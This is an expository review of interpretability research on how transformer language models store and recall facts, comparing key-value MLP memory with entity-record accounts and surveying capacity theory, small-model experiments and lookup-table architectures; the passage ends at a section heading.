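# Key-Value Memory or Structured Entity State: Two Accounts of How Language Models Recall Facts

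## How a language model recalls a fact, and two accounts of what it is doing

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training sets the network's weights, which usually number in the billions and then stay fixed. Given the prompt "Paris is in the country of", such a model assigns most of its probability to "France". The prompt doesn't contain that answer, so it must come from the weights. Researchers call the process of retrieving it factual recall.

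Researchers have developed two descriptions of that process in parallel. One treats certain layers of the network as a lookup table that matches its input against stored keys and returns the corresponding values. The other treats the vector that the network builds for Paris as a description of the city, from which later parts of the network extract the country, language or continent, depending on the prompt.

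Both accounts write a fact as a subject (Paris), a relation (country) and an attribute (France). The entity is the person, place or thing that the subject names, in this case the city.

### The parts of the network

The models in question are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a few dozen layers. The layers add to the vectors and never overwrite them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the vector x at one token position after layer ℓ as

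x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m that of its MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). This running vector is the residual stream. Because contributions only add up, something that layer 3 writes is still there at layer 30 unless another layer cancels it. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares the directions in this space to sliders. A direction stands for some property, such as being in Europe, and the heads and MLP layers push its slider up or down.

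Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one token position to another. Because these models process text from left to right, a head scores how well the current position matches only itself and earlier positions. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted sum of those positions' linearly transformed vectors to the current vector.

In "Paris is in the country of", the subject comes first, so that restriction makes the vector at "Paris" the same whether the prompt goes on to mention the country, the river or the mayor. Anything the network adds at that position therefore can't depend on the relation. A lookup that needs both subject and relation can only happen at a later position, where information about both can be combined.

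MLP layers process each position separately. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, which is one reason to look for facts there.

### Keys and values inside an MLP layer

Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the residual-stream vector at one position, and i runs over the layer's neurons. The vector kᵢ holds the weights leading into neuron i, and vᵢ holds the weights leading out of it. The function f is nonlinear. One example is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

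Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed interpreting this sum as a memory ("feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer). The product kᵢ · x is large when x points the same way as kᵢ, so it measures how well the input matches a key. The function f removes the poor matches, and the neuron adds its value vᵢ scaled by the resulting coefficient. Suppose that at the token "Paris" one neuron's key gives a product of 3, and another neuron's key, which matches names of chemical elements, gives −1. With ReLU the coefficients are 3 and 0, so the two neurons together return 3v₁. If adding v₁ raises the probability of "France", the layer has in effect looked up Paris and returned its country.

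An MLP layer resembles a lookup table only in part. In the neural memories that inspired the comparison, a softmax makes the coefficients sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. An MLP layer doesn't constrain its coefficients this way. It can return almost nothing for an input that matches no key, and it can return many values together. In the model that Geva and colleagues examined for the 2020 paper, each layer had 4,096 key-value pairs and a typical input activated hundreds of them, so the output was usually a blend of values rather than a single retrieved item.

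The key-value reading also applies to newer models, with small changes. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restores the constant terms, which shift each key's threshold and add a fixed vector to the output. Models in the Llama and Qwen families multiply each coefficient by an additional gating term, but the layer still returns a weighted sum of value vectors.

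A looser version of the idea does without the link between one key and one neuron. For Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a key is the whole pattern of neuron activity that a subject's name produces, and the layer's second weight matrix W maps that pattern to a value: Wk ≈ v. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, a short course text, explain how one matrix can hold many pairs at once. Build W by summing the products vᵢkᵢᵀ over all the pairs. If the keys have length one and stand at right angles to each other, multiplying W by one key cancels every term but its own and returns exactly the right value. With more keys than dimensions the keys must overlap, and the values come back with some error. On this version no single neuron need matter much to any single fact. (Attention heads also have vectors that go by the names "key"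 and "value". They have nothing to do with these.)

The formula itself is not evidence for any of this, because it is an identity that also holds for an MLP that recognises handwritten digits. Beckmann notes that any matrix multiplication can be read by columns, as combining many inputs into one output, or by rows, as one input retrieving many outputs. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writing about how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, goes further. Over any finite list of inputs, every neuron in every network is trivially a lookup table, which lists one activation for LeBron James and another for Aaron Judge. So the statement that MLP layers are key-value memories is, on its own, close to unfalsifiable. Its empirical content comes from two more specific claims, about what the keys respond to (a phrase, an entity, or an entity together with a relation) and about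 what the values contain (one attribute or many).

### Recall in three steps

In 2023, Geva and colleagues blocked attention and switched off layers in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and used the results to outline how a model recalls a fact. Most later work starts from that outline.

Recall begins with enrichment, in which the early and middle MLP layers add information about the entity at the last token of the subject's name. This is the first position where the whole name is available. In "Barack Obama", for example, "Barack" alone doesn't identify the person. After enrichment, the vector at "Paris" should contain information related to France, French, Europe and much else, whichever relation the prompt names next.

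Attention heads then carry information about the relation from "is in the country of" to the final position, where the network produces the next token.

In the last step, extraction, heads in the upper layers at the final position attend back to the subject's last token and bring forward the attribute that fits the relation. *Dissecting Recall* describes this as the final position querying the enriched subject. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports a consistent order in four newer models. The relation takes effect at the final position 10 to 16 tested layers before the entity does, even though information about the entity is available early at its own token.

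This outline simplifies what the network does. Geva and colleagues found that the extracting heads often store subject-attribute pairs in their own weights, so a head may be able to produce "France" from a vector that only identifies Paris. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) adds that many heads do not respond to the query as a whole. Some extract particular attributes of the subject regardless of the relation in the prompt, while others promote a whole class of answers that fit the relation, such as all countries, regardless of the subject. The model outputs "France" because it is the one token that both kinds of head promote. "Querying" is therefore a fair description of the heads' combined effect, but often not of what any single head does.

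### What each side claims

The key-value account treats knowledge as stored associations. In the 2020 paper, keys correspond to patterns in the training text and values to predictions about what follows those patterns. Meng and colleagues apply this idea to facts, proposing that an MLP layer in the middle of the network takes an encoding of the subject as input and outputs memorised properties of it. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses the account to construct MLPs that store a chosen set of key-value mappings. Earlier work had mostly searched for such mappings in trained models.

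Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave the classic statement of the entity-state account in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They studied the models BART and T5 on short texts about changing situations. In one example, a chest contains a key and the reader's character picks up the key, which leaves the chest empty, though the text never says so. Li and colleagues argue that the models' vectors for such objects track these changes, and they call the representations "structured, queryable and manipulable".

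They also say explicitly that their experiments concern situations described in the text, not background knowledge stored in the weights, so applying the account to Paris and France goes beyond what they tested. The "queryable" part transfers easily, since the enriched subject vector of the three-step outline looks like something that later heads query. The part about updating transfers less well, because a model that predicts stories must constantly revise the state of the chest, while the country of Paris almost never changes in the training text. A model can do well by memorising the country and the currency separately, without ever working out one from the other.

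Described this way, the two accounts are largely about different things. The key-value account concerns how the weights store a fact about Paris even when the input doesn't mention Paris, while the entity-state account concerns activations, meaning what the residual stream contains once the input does. Beckmann suggests a parallel with philosophers' distinction between dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, and occurrent beliefs, which are active at a given moment. A person can have both kinds of belief, and both accounts could likewise be true of the same network. For example, an early MLP layer might match a key for Paris and return a value that is itself a description of Paris, from which attention heads then extract individual attributes.

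### Fact table, entity record, coherent entity state

The disagreement that remains is easier to see with three possibilities on the table instead of two.

A **fact table** has a separate entry, T(subject, relation), for each pair of subject and relation, and that entry is the answer. For 1,000 cities and 10 relations, the table has 10,000 entries. The entry for Paris and country is no more closely related to the entry for Paris and currency than to the entry for Oslo and currency.

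An **entity record** has one entry per entity. The subject leads to a bundle of attributes (a₁, a₂, …, a₁₀), and a reader, meaning any later component that extracts a particular attribute, picks out the one that the relation calls for. There are now 1,000 entries, each ten times as large, so the same amount of information is just organised differently. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, expresses this possibility as a causal model for cities. The model has separate variables for country, continent and language, plus one for the attribute that the prompt asks about. It has no arrow from country to continent, and intervening on the country variable changes the output only if the prompt asks for the country.

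Adding those arrows gives a **coherent entity state**, in which the attributes depend on one another, so that changing one changes others that follow from it. Even this may not count as a "world model", depending on the definition. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), for instance, also requires that the model not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

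Both camps treat the entity record as part of their own account. For Meng and colleagues, the key depends only on the subject, so their memory is effectively a store of entity records. Google DeepMind's team formally defines fact lookup as a map from an entity to a tuple of facts, such as an athlete's sport and team, and calls this a lookup table. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) search for "entity cells", single neurons whose key responds to one entity across varied prompts and whose value writes a representation of that entity into the residual stream. Such a neuron fits both accounts because it is a key-value pair that stores an entity representation.

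*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) makes the sharpest attempt to set the two accounts against each other, but it also ends up near this middle ground. It contrasts an MLP that needs an entry for every subject-relation pair with a design in which each subject's vector is a sum of its attributes and a small MLP only selects among them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues present the second design as an alternative to key-value memory, and it is one in the sense that the MLP no longer stores the facts. The facts are instead stored in the table of subject vectors, which has one row per subject, and they report that the total parameter count is similar. The selector therefore replaces the fact table in the MLP, but the model still does a lookup one step earlier, when it retrieves the subject's vector.

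Fan-out is the use of one internal representation by many different later computations. If readers for country, language and currency all draw their answers from the one vector at "Paris", the model is not using a fact table. But this pattern also fits both an entity record and a coherent entity state, so it can't be used to tell them apart either.

The conclusion against the fact table holds only if the vector already contains the attributes. Many separate databases can use the same passport number without the number containing its holder's address. Similarly, the vector at "Paris" could carry only an identifier for the city, while each component that reads it keeps its own table of countries or currencies. Many components would then share one representation, but the facts would still be stored in a fact table, split up by relation. This possibility deserves attention because attention heads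 do seem to hold some subject-attribute pairs of their own.

### Paris in Japan

Suppose a researcher edits the network to change the country of Paris to Japan, then uses four prompts to ask for the city's country, language, continent and currency.

A fact table and an entity record both give the answers Japan, French, Europe and euro, but they differ in where the researcher can change the country. An entity record stores the country in the vector at "Paris", before the relation appears in the prompt, so the researcher can change it there. A fact table stores no country at that position, so the researcher has to change the particular entry that the subject and relation jointly select.

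With a coherent entity state, the other answers should shift too, most naturally to Japanese, Asia and yen, though the new fact alone doesn't determine them. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a new fact often leaves many possible worlds open. If we are told that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, we can't tell whether both are American or both are Canadian. Paris could be in Japan because the city has somehow moved, in which case the continent is Asia, or because Japan has annexed it, in which case the continent is still Europe and people there still speak French. A coherent reasoner might give either set of answers.

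If the model holds a coherent state, then over many such changes an entity's attributes should change together to the degree that they constrain each other, and in the right direction. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *RAVEL*, a dataset of entities and their attributes, that a city's country entails its continent but not the other way round. Changing a French city's country to Japan should therefore tend to change its continent to Asia, whereas changing its continent to Asia should displace France as its country without settling on any particular replacement.

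The direction of influence between facts matters because an entity record can seem coherent even when the network doesn't compute one fact from another. Google DeepMind's team observes that memorising two strongly correlated facts together should take less capacity than memorising them separately. A record compressed in this way might store "France" and "French" along overlapping directions, so that changing either would also change the other. This effect should be about equally strong both ways. A coherent-looking answer can also arise later in the network, after the model has used the entity's vector. A later layer might retrieve Japan for Paris and then yen for Japan, while the vector at "Paris" still contains the euro.

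The researcher can also make the opposite error and miss a real dependence. If the network works out the currency from the country in layer 8 and the researcher changes the country in layer 20, the old currency is already in the residual stream, so the model will still give it as the answer.

### Five tests

Each of the five tests in the table below separates at least one possibility from the others, under idealised conditions.

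Removing a neuron is informative only if storage is fairly concentrated. If each fact is spread over thousands of neurons, as the looser version of the key-value reading allows, removing one should have very little effect under all three possibilities. Yona and colleagues do find neurons that can be suppressed to impair recall about one entity without affecting others, most clearly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

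Researchers swap an attribute by patching, which means replacing an internal activation with one from another run to see whether the output changes. *RAVEL* replaces the part of the Paris vector that seems to encode the continent with the corresponding part from a run on Tokyo, then checks whether the continent becomes Asia and the language remains French. Its scoring therefore rewards anything that behaves like an entity record, in which one attribute can change while the others stay the same. But with linked attributes such as country and continent, a coherent state would change both and lose points for it.

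An edit changes the model's weights, not its activations. The test is whether the edit has a ripple effect, meaning that it also changes related facts that should follow from the edited one. Ripple effects are stronger evidence for coherence than their absence is against it, because a crude edit may miss the place where the network computes the related facts.

How much does a model have to learn about a new entity before it can answer every question about it? Ravfogel and colleagues test a version of this question in small transformers by freezing the MLP and supplying new subject vectors. The selector still picks out the right attributes much of the time, as we would expect if it reads records.

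A model's mistakes are also evidence of how it recalls facts. A model that confuses entries within a record will answer "French" when the prompt asks for the country. Errors that agree with one another are harder to interpret than they seem. A model that mistakes Paris for the town in Texas will answer United States, English and dollar, but it may simply have retrieved the entire wrong record. An error would help distinguish the two accounts if one wrong attribute led to matching errors in others while the rest of the description still fit the French city.

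| Test | Fact table | Entity record | Coherent entity state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one neuron | One fact about Paris disappears and the others survive | Many facts about Paris weaken together; other cities keep theirs | Many facts about Paris weaken together, and losing the country also disturbs the continent and currency |
| Swapping one attribute in the vector at "Paris" | Impossible: the vector identifies the city but holds no country to swap | The country changes; language, continent and currency stay | The country changes and the continent tends to follow, if the swap comes early enough |
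| Editing one fact in the weights | That fact and its paraphrases change, nothing else | That attribute changes wherever a reader uses it; the other attributes stay | Related facts change as well (ripple effects) |
| Adding a new entity | The model must learn a separate entry for every relation | One new vector works with all existing readers, but it must include every attribute | A few attributes are enough, and others follow from them |
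| Kinds of error | Isolated mistakes, with no pull towards the subject's other attributes | Right subject, wrong relation ("French" for the country), or an attribute of a similar entity | One wrong attribute brings matching errors: a wrong country comes with that country's continent and currency |

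## Mathematical models of fact storage and the small transformers that test them

In a large pretrained model, nobody knows beforehand where the weights store a given fact, so a surprising test result may only reflect a flaw in the test. Theorists avoid this problem by designing networks whose storage they know exactly, and experimenters by training small transformers on made-up facts. Their work shows that a transformer can hold either a fact table or an entity record, and how many parameters each needs. It also gives some idea of which one training produces when either would work.

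### Many facts in one matrix

The simplest key-value memory is the single matrix described earlier, W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, which adds up one outer product of value and key for each of N facts. Suppose that all keys and values are vectors of length one with d entries. Looking up fact j then gives

Wkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ, summed over every i other than j

The first part is the right value, and the rest is interference from other facts. Avoiding all interference requires keys at right angles to one another, and a d-dimensional space has room for only d such keys. With d = 1,000, a matrix of a million parameters would then hold a thousand facts.

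Overlapping keys let the memory store many more facts, because a language model only has to score the right token above every other, not recover vⱼ exactly. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with Wkⱼ. Two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, positive or negative. When the model scores a wrong answer, almost every stored fact contributes the product of two such numbers, one from the keys and one from the values, or about 1/d. The signs are random, so N contributions add up to roughly √N/d, while the right answer scores about 1. For d = 1,000, this interference is about 0.1 with 10,000 facts. With a million facts it would be about 1, and the memory would fail.

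Capacity therefore grows with d², the number of parameters. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove this up to logarithmic factors for random, fixed keys and values. Their proof requires each key to have its own value. When many keys share a value, as thousands of French towns share France, a single matrix may hold only about d facts. They also prove that an MLP's capacity grows with the number of neurons times d. The small memories they trained follow both predictions.

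Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, work out how much room for error such a memory leaves. They define the margin as the gap between the right answer's score and a competitor's. For random embeddings, F facts and m neurons, the margin of the MLP they construct is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant, the 1 is the signal and the root is the interference. A margin just above zero isn't enough inside a transformer, because attention delivers a slightly wrong key. In their experiments, MLPs that recalled every fact from clean keys still gave wrong answers inside a transformer until the margin had grown. Clustered keys shrink it too. If Oslo and Bergen have similar vectors, looking up one partly activates the other.

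Garcia and colleagues also show that, under a mild condition, any MLP is exactly equivalent to a memory of this kind over a list of its own inputs and outputs. Like the key-value formula, this result is too general to be evidence about how language models store facts. The capacity results are more useful because they estimate how many parameters each fact requires.

### One entry for each fact

The memory described so far has only keys and values, with no separate relation. Nichani and colleagues add relations in a single-layer transformer. Each prompt contains a subject token and a relation token among irrelevant ones. Attention heads select these two tokens and add their embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The MLP then uses the sum as a key and returns the answer.

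This is a fact table in the strict sense, since each subject-relation pair has its own key. For S subjects and R relations, the number of parameters it needs is roughly proportional to S × R. Nichani and colleagues prove that no other design can do much better with fixed embeddings. If the facts are random, a network that answers every question correctly must store at least SR log D bits, where D is the number of possible answers to each relation.

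Theorists still use fact tables as a starting assumption. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) construct an MLP by hand, with three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer. One neuron returns the answer from the subject and relation, and the other two return a missing relation or subject. They then freeze this MLP and study how attention learns to use it. Similar attention patterns appear in their experiments with a pretrained MLP.

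A second construction from Nichani and colleagues has no MLP. Its attention heads map the subject to the sum of all answers for that subject, and the relation to the sum of all answers that fit that relation. If the subject is Paris and the relation is country, the first sum might contain France, French and Europe, and the second France, Japan and Brazil. France scores highest because it is the only answer in both sums. *Summing Up the Facts* reported much the same pattern in pretrained models.

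The subject's half of this construction is an entity record, much like the memory that Meng and colleagues proposed.

Both constructions leave the embeddings fixed and exclude them from the parameter count. Nichani and colleagues justify this by noting that embeddings serve the whole network, so they can't be tailored to a memory in one layer. That is a fair assumption about one layer of a large model, but ordinary training does change the embeddings, and the alternative design depends on those changes.

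### All of a subject's answers in one vector

Ravfogel and colleagues consider N subjects, each with one attribute for each of R relations. Every relation is a random one-to-one pairing of subjects with attributes. All relations use the same N attributes, so the relation can't be inferred from the attribute alone.

The construction first gives each attribute a code of 6 log₂ N entries, each +1 or −1. Codes of that length can overlap so little that the output layer can distinguish them all. A subject's embedding stacks the codes of its R attributes in R blocks, followed by one spare entry set to zero. This embedding is a sum of attribute vectors, because each code can be written as a full-length vector with zeros outside its own block.

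A relation's embedding is zero everywhere except in the spare entry, which holds the relation's number j. Attention adds the two embeddings, so the vector at the final position contains all R codes and the number j.

The MLP still has to pick out block j. For each block ℓ it computes 2|j − ℓ|, which is zero for block j and at least 2 for every other block. It then shrinks each entry of the block towards zero by that amount, stopping at zero. Since all entries are +1 or −1, this erases every block except block j, which is unchanged. Adding up the blocks then leaves the code of the right attribute. Nothing in this MLP is specific to any particular subject or fact.

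The embedding dimension is

d = 6R log₂ N + 1

For 4,096 subjects, log₂ N is 12, so each code has 72 entries. Eight relations need 576 entries, and the spare entry brings the dimension to 577. Doubling the number of subjects to 8,192 adds 32,768 facts but only 48 dimensions. The number of neurons in the selector also grows in proportion to R log N, whereas an MLP that worked as a fact table would have to double in size when the number of subjects doubled.

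### What training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. As a control, they trained the same networks with the subjects' embeddings frozen at their random starting values.

With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise all the facts for 16 relations. With frozen embeddings, the networks needed 512. The construction would use 1,153 dimensions for the same task, so training packs the attributes much more tightly. (The researchers tried only a few sizes, and a learned model with 64 dimensions already reached 99% accuracy.)

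They also kept eight relations and varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. With learned embeddings, the required embedding dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theory predicts. With frozen embeddings, the required dimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP's width was fixed, and roughly with the square root of that number when the MLP widened along with the embeddings. The square root makes sense because the MLP's parameter count then grows with the square of the embedding dimension.

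The learned subject vectors did contain the attributes. For each relation, a linear map fitted on some subjects recovered the attributes of others almost perfectly. The researchers could also use these maps to change a subject's attribute for one relation. The model then gave the new answer for that relation and mostly kept its answers for the others, as expected if the vector works like an entity record.

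The researchers used the same maps to compute new subject vectors for the frozen-MLP test. They drew new random facts and calculated, for each subject, the smallest vector that the existing maps would turn into the new attributes. An MLP that had memorised the old facts would have scored at chance. The models with frozen embeddings scored close to chance, while those with learned embeddings answered many of the new questions correctly.

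Garcia and colleagues did roughly the reverse. They built transformers whose MLPs store the facts, then replaced an MLP with one that stored a changed set. The answers changed for the edited facts and stayed the same for almost all the others. So a small transformer's facts can follow either the subject vector or the MLP, depending on how the researchers set it up.

When models are too small for their facts, those with learned embeddings also make different errors from those with frozen embeddings. With 16 relations and 48 dimensions, a learned-embedding model reached 59% accuracy, and in 84% of its errors it gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation. A frozen-embedding model with similar accuracy, 55%, made this mistake in 39% of its errors. At about 7% accuracy, the shares were 78% for learned embeddings and 10% for frozen ones.

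These results support using error type to distinguish the two designs, but the difference is one of degree. Random wrong answers would name another attribute of the same subject 0.37% of the time, so even the frozen model did so a hundred times more often than chance. The associative-memory arithmetic suggests that this happens because keys overlap. If keys are sums of subject and relation vectors, the keys for Paris-country and Paris-language share half their content, so interference favours the subject's other answers. Paris-country and Oslo-country overlap just as much, but thousands of keys share a relation, and each promotes a different answer. A real fact table can therefore make some of the errors we would expect from a record.

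### Has the table only moved?

The logarithm makes the selector design seem to need far fewer parameters than it does. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total parameter count is similar, and the worked case shows that the parameters are in the table of subject vectors. With 4,096 subjects, the table has 4,096 rows of 577 numbers, about 2.4 million in all. Doubling the number of subjects to 8,192 more than doubles the table, to about 5.1 million numbers, but hardly enlarges the selector.

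Eight random pairings of 4,096 subjects with 4,096 attributes contain about 350,000 bits of information, which a network of any design has to store.

Even so, the experiments show a change in how facts are organized as well as where they are stored. The facts end up grouped by subject, as in an entity record, and one generic mechanism reads all of them. The frozen control shows that, with 512 dimensions, the rest of the network can hold all the facts by itself. Networks of that size with learned embeddings still put the attributes in the subject vectors, so a lack of space did not force this outcome. Storing facts in the embeddings may also save computation, because fetching a row takes almost no computation, whereas every neuron in an ordinary MLP takes part in processing every token.

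The experiments can't show whether a network would build a coherent entity state. Because the facts are random, a subject's attribute for one relation gives no clue to its attribute for another, so there is nothing for a coherent state to capture. Countries and currencies, by contrast, are correlated, and Ravfogel and colleagues list the absence of such correlations among their study's limitations.

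Names also make it harder to extend these results to real models. Each subject in these experiments is a single token with its own row in the embedding table. "Barack Obama" has no such row in a typical language model, and a vocabulary of around a hundred thousand tokens can't include every person, company and film. The model has to recognise the combination of tokens and then write the record into the residual stream. Something in its early or middle layers must store what to write, and an MLP acting as a key-value memory is an obvious candidate. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that in real models the structure may only emerge in intermediate layers. In that case, the MLPs again store much of the table, with one entry per entity.

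Their results on pretrained models fit this description. They trained linear probes (linear maps that read a property from a model's activations) on five models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, to predict the answer's output vector from the subject's vector. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right token ranks first, ½ when it ranks second, and so on. The best layer's average score across the models was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. The best layers were usually in the second half of the network, which is consistent with enrichment.

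These results are much weaker evidence than the small-model experiments. For people, the probes scored 0.44 on the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the name, so part of the final score must come from common answers and hints in the tokens. On a separate set of Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the best probes ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer. So the attributes of real entities can be partly read from their vectors. But Ravfogel and colleagues changed attributes only in the small transformers, so their probes don't show that a pretrained model reads its answers from the same place.

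### Facts that take two steps

Ravfogel and colleagues study questions that chain relations, so that the answer to one is the subject of the next, such as "What is the currency of the country that Paris is in?" Their theorems describe two ways to answer in a single pass, without writing down the intermediate answer.

The network can store the results of all possible chains in the first subject's vector. With N subjects and R relations, chains of k steps require a vector dimension of order Rᵏ log N. For 4,096 subjects, 8 relations and 72 entries per code, two steps need 64 blocks, or about 4,600 dimensions, and three steps need about 37,000. Alternatively, the vectors can stay small if the MLPs have a number of neurons proportional to N × R. The MLPs then act as a fact table, with one lookup per step. A lower bound proves that a network can't keep both the vectors and the MLPs small, although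 the bound is loose for vectors of intermediate size.

Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, removes the problem. Once the model has written "France", it can fetch the row for France and select the currency. A one-layer network with a dimension of order R log N + k is then enough for any number of steps. In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, models that had learned embeddings and wrote out the steps were nearly perfect even on four-step chains with 16 relations. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the chains grew longer. But these models had only one layer, and the constructions that answer in one pass use one layer per step, so having too few layers may explain part of the fall.

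### When vectors contain more than the training facts

Random pairings leave nothing for a network to infer, but many real facts form connected structures. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a network memorises such a structure. The facts are the edges of a graph, each stating that one node is next to another.

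They distinguish two ways to score how well node v follows node u. In associative memory, the score is Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where the embeddings Φ are arbitrary labels and the matrix W stores which nodes are neighbours. In geometric memory, the score is Φ(u) · Φ(v), and the arrangement of the embeddings stores the graph. Two nodes several steps apart can then have similar vectors even if they never appeared together in training.

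The main test uses a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead away from one central node. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on every edge, in both directions. On 75% of the paths, they also trained the models to name the first node after the centre when given the node at the far end. They then tested the models on the remaining paths. A model with an associative memory would have to trace each path back one edge at a time, and no training example would show whether the intermediate steps were right. The researchers argue that the difficulty of learning this should grow exponentially with path length.

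Transformers learned it anyway, as did models with Mamba, a different architecture. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and paths of up to ten steps, accuracy on the unseen paths reached 100%, though it was lower on some of the larger graphs. The two ends of a path had more similar embeddings than nodes from different paths, so a single comparison could replace following the path step by step.

The authors find this hard to explain because an associative memory would have fitted the training edges equally well. They go through four possible reasons for the geometry and reject each of them:

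- The path questions might have forced the model to learn about distant nodes, but the geometry also appeared in models that saw only edges.
- The networks might have been too small for a lookup table. On small graphs, however, the same architectures could memorise all the edges with frozen embeddings.
- Gradient descent might find the geometry more easily. In fact, on a small path-star graph the associative solution took two training steps and the geometric one about a hundred.
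- The geometry might be a more compact description of the data. For sparse graphs like these, the associative version needs at most about twice as many bits, and sometimes no more at all.

A partial explanation comes from a two-layer model that can't use ordinary associative memory. In this model, training aligns the embeddings with the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. These eigenvectors change slowly from one node to its neighbours, so they also reflect which nodes are a few steps apart. This explains where the information about distant nodes comes from, but not why a deeper network, which could use either associative memory or the geometry, would settle on the geometry.

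Of all the small-model results, this comes closest to a coherent entity state, because the vectors contain relationships that no single training example gave. It therefore shows more than a table being moved, which the random-fact experiments can't do. But the relationship is only closeness in a graph. Placing the vector for Paris near those of other French things is still far from representing Paris so that its use of the euro follows from its being in France. Noroozizadeh and colleagues regard associative memory as a sufficient description for disconnected facts, and they don't know whether their results extend to natural language. They also expect that storing facts in such an interdependent form would make them harder to edit one at a time.

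### Models with a lookup table built in

Engineers have also added explicit lookup tables to full-sized language models. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) replaced up to three of a transformer's MLP layers with memory layers. A memory layer compares its input with a large set of learned keys, chooses the few best matches and returns a weighted average of their values. Each key joins one half-key from each of two smaller sets, so about a thousand half-keys per set are enough to address a million values.

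The gains on factual questions were large. A standard model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 32.6 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Adding a memory of a million values raised this to 42.9, and 64 million values raised it to 62.1. Llama 2 7B, trained with ten times as much computation, scored 64.0. The gap was wider on Natural Questions, another question set, where the model with the largest memory scored 20.8 and Llama 2 7B scored 25.1.

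Extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. Berges and colleagues compared the million-value model with a mixture-of-experts model of similar total size, which has many alternative MLPs and uses only a few for each token. The mixture-of-experts model scored 31.5 on TriviaQA. This suggests that a table is an efficient place to store facts, but it doesn't show that ordinary MLPs already work like one, or how the table organises its contents. The input to a memory layer has already passed through attention, so a key might respond to Paris alone or to Paris together with "country". Berges and colleagues describe their evidence on factuality as only "high level". Replacing more than three MLP layers made the model worse, so the lookups couldn't fully replace ordinary layers.

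*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the text itself as the key. Its module, Engram, converts the last two and the last three tokens at each position into row numbers in a very large table. It fetches those rows, reduces their weight if they don't fit the current context, and adds the result to the residual stream. After "Alexander the Great", it retrieves the same rows whether the text goes on to ask about his birthplace or his teacher. The table is therefore closer to a set of entity records, or of entity identifiers, than to a fact table.

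Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model that had the same total of 26.7 billion parameters and used the same number per token. Engram has fewer experts, which frees 5.7 billion parameters for the table. Its factual gains were small, from 48.8 to 50.7 on TriviaQA and from 19.2 to 19.4 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the score rose from 50.9 to 55.9. If the table helped mainly by storing more facts, we would expect larger gains on the factual questions than on BBH.

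Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table spares the early layers from assembling familiar phrases. They cite an earlier analysis of "Diana, Princess of Wales", in which a model's vector at "Wales" first represented the country, then the title, and only at layer 6 Diana herself. In their own comparison, the vectors at the ends of names in layer 5 of Engram most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without a table. Looking up phrases seems to give the network a useful entity vector sooner, leaving more layers for later processing.

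They also switched the table off in the trained model, which then kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge, but the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that factual recall in this model depends on the table. The network had never trained without the table, and Cheng and colleagues warn that this mismatch can add noise to the results. Recall would also depend on the table if Alexander's row only identified him and later layers used it to find his birthplace in their own weights. Switching off the whole table removes both the identifier and any attributes stored with it, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

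## Evidence from individual neurons

Switching off a table's entries one at a time might show whether it holds attributes or only identifiers, which switching off the whole table can't do. In the key-value account, each neuron in an MLP layer is an entry. Researchers can check which inputs activate a neuron and which words it makes more likely, then change its activation to see which facts the model recalls less well.

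### Neurons for phrases and topics

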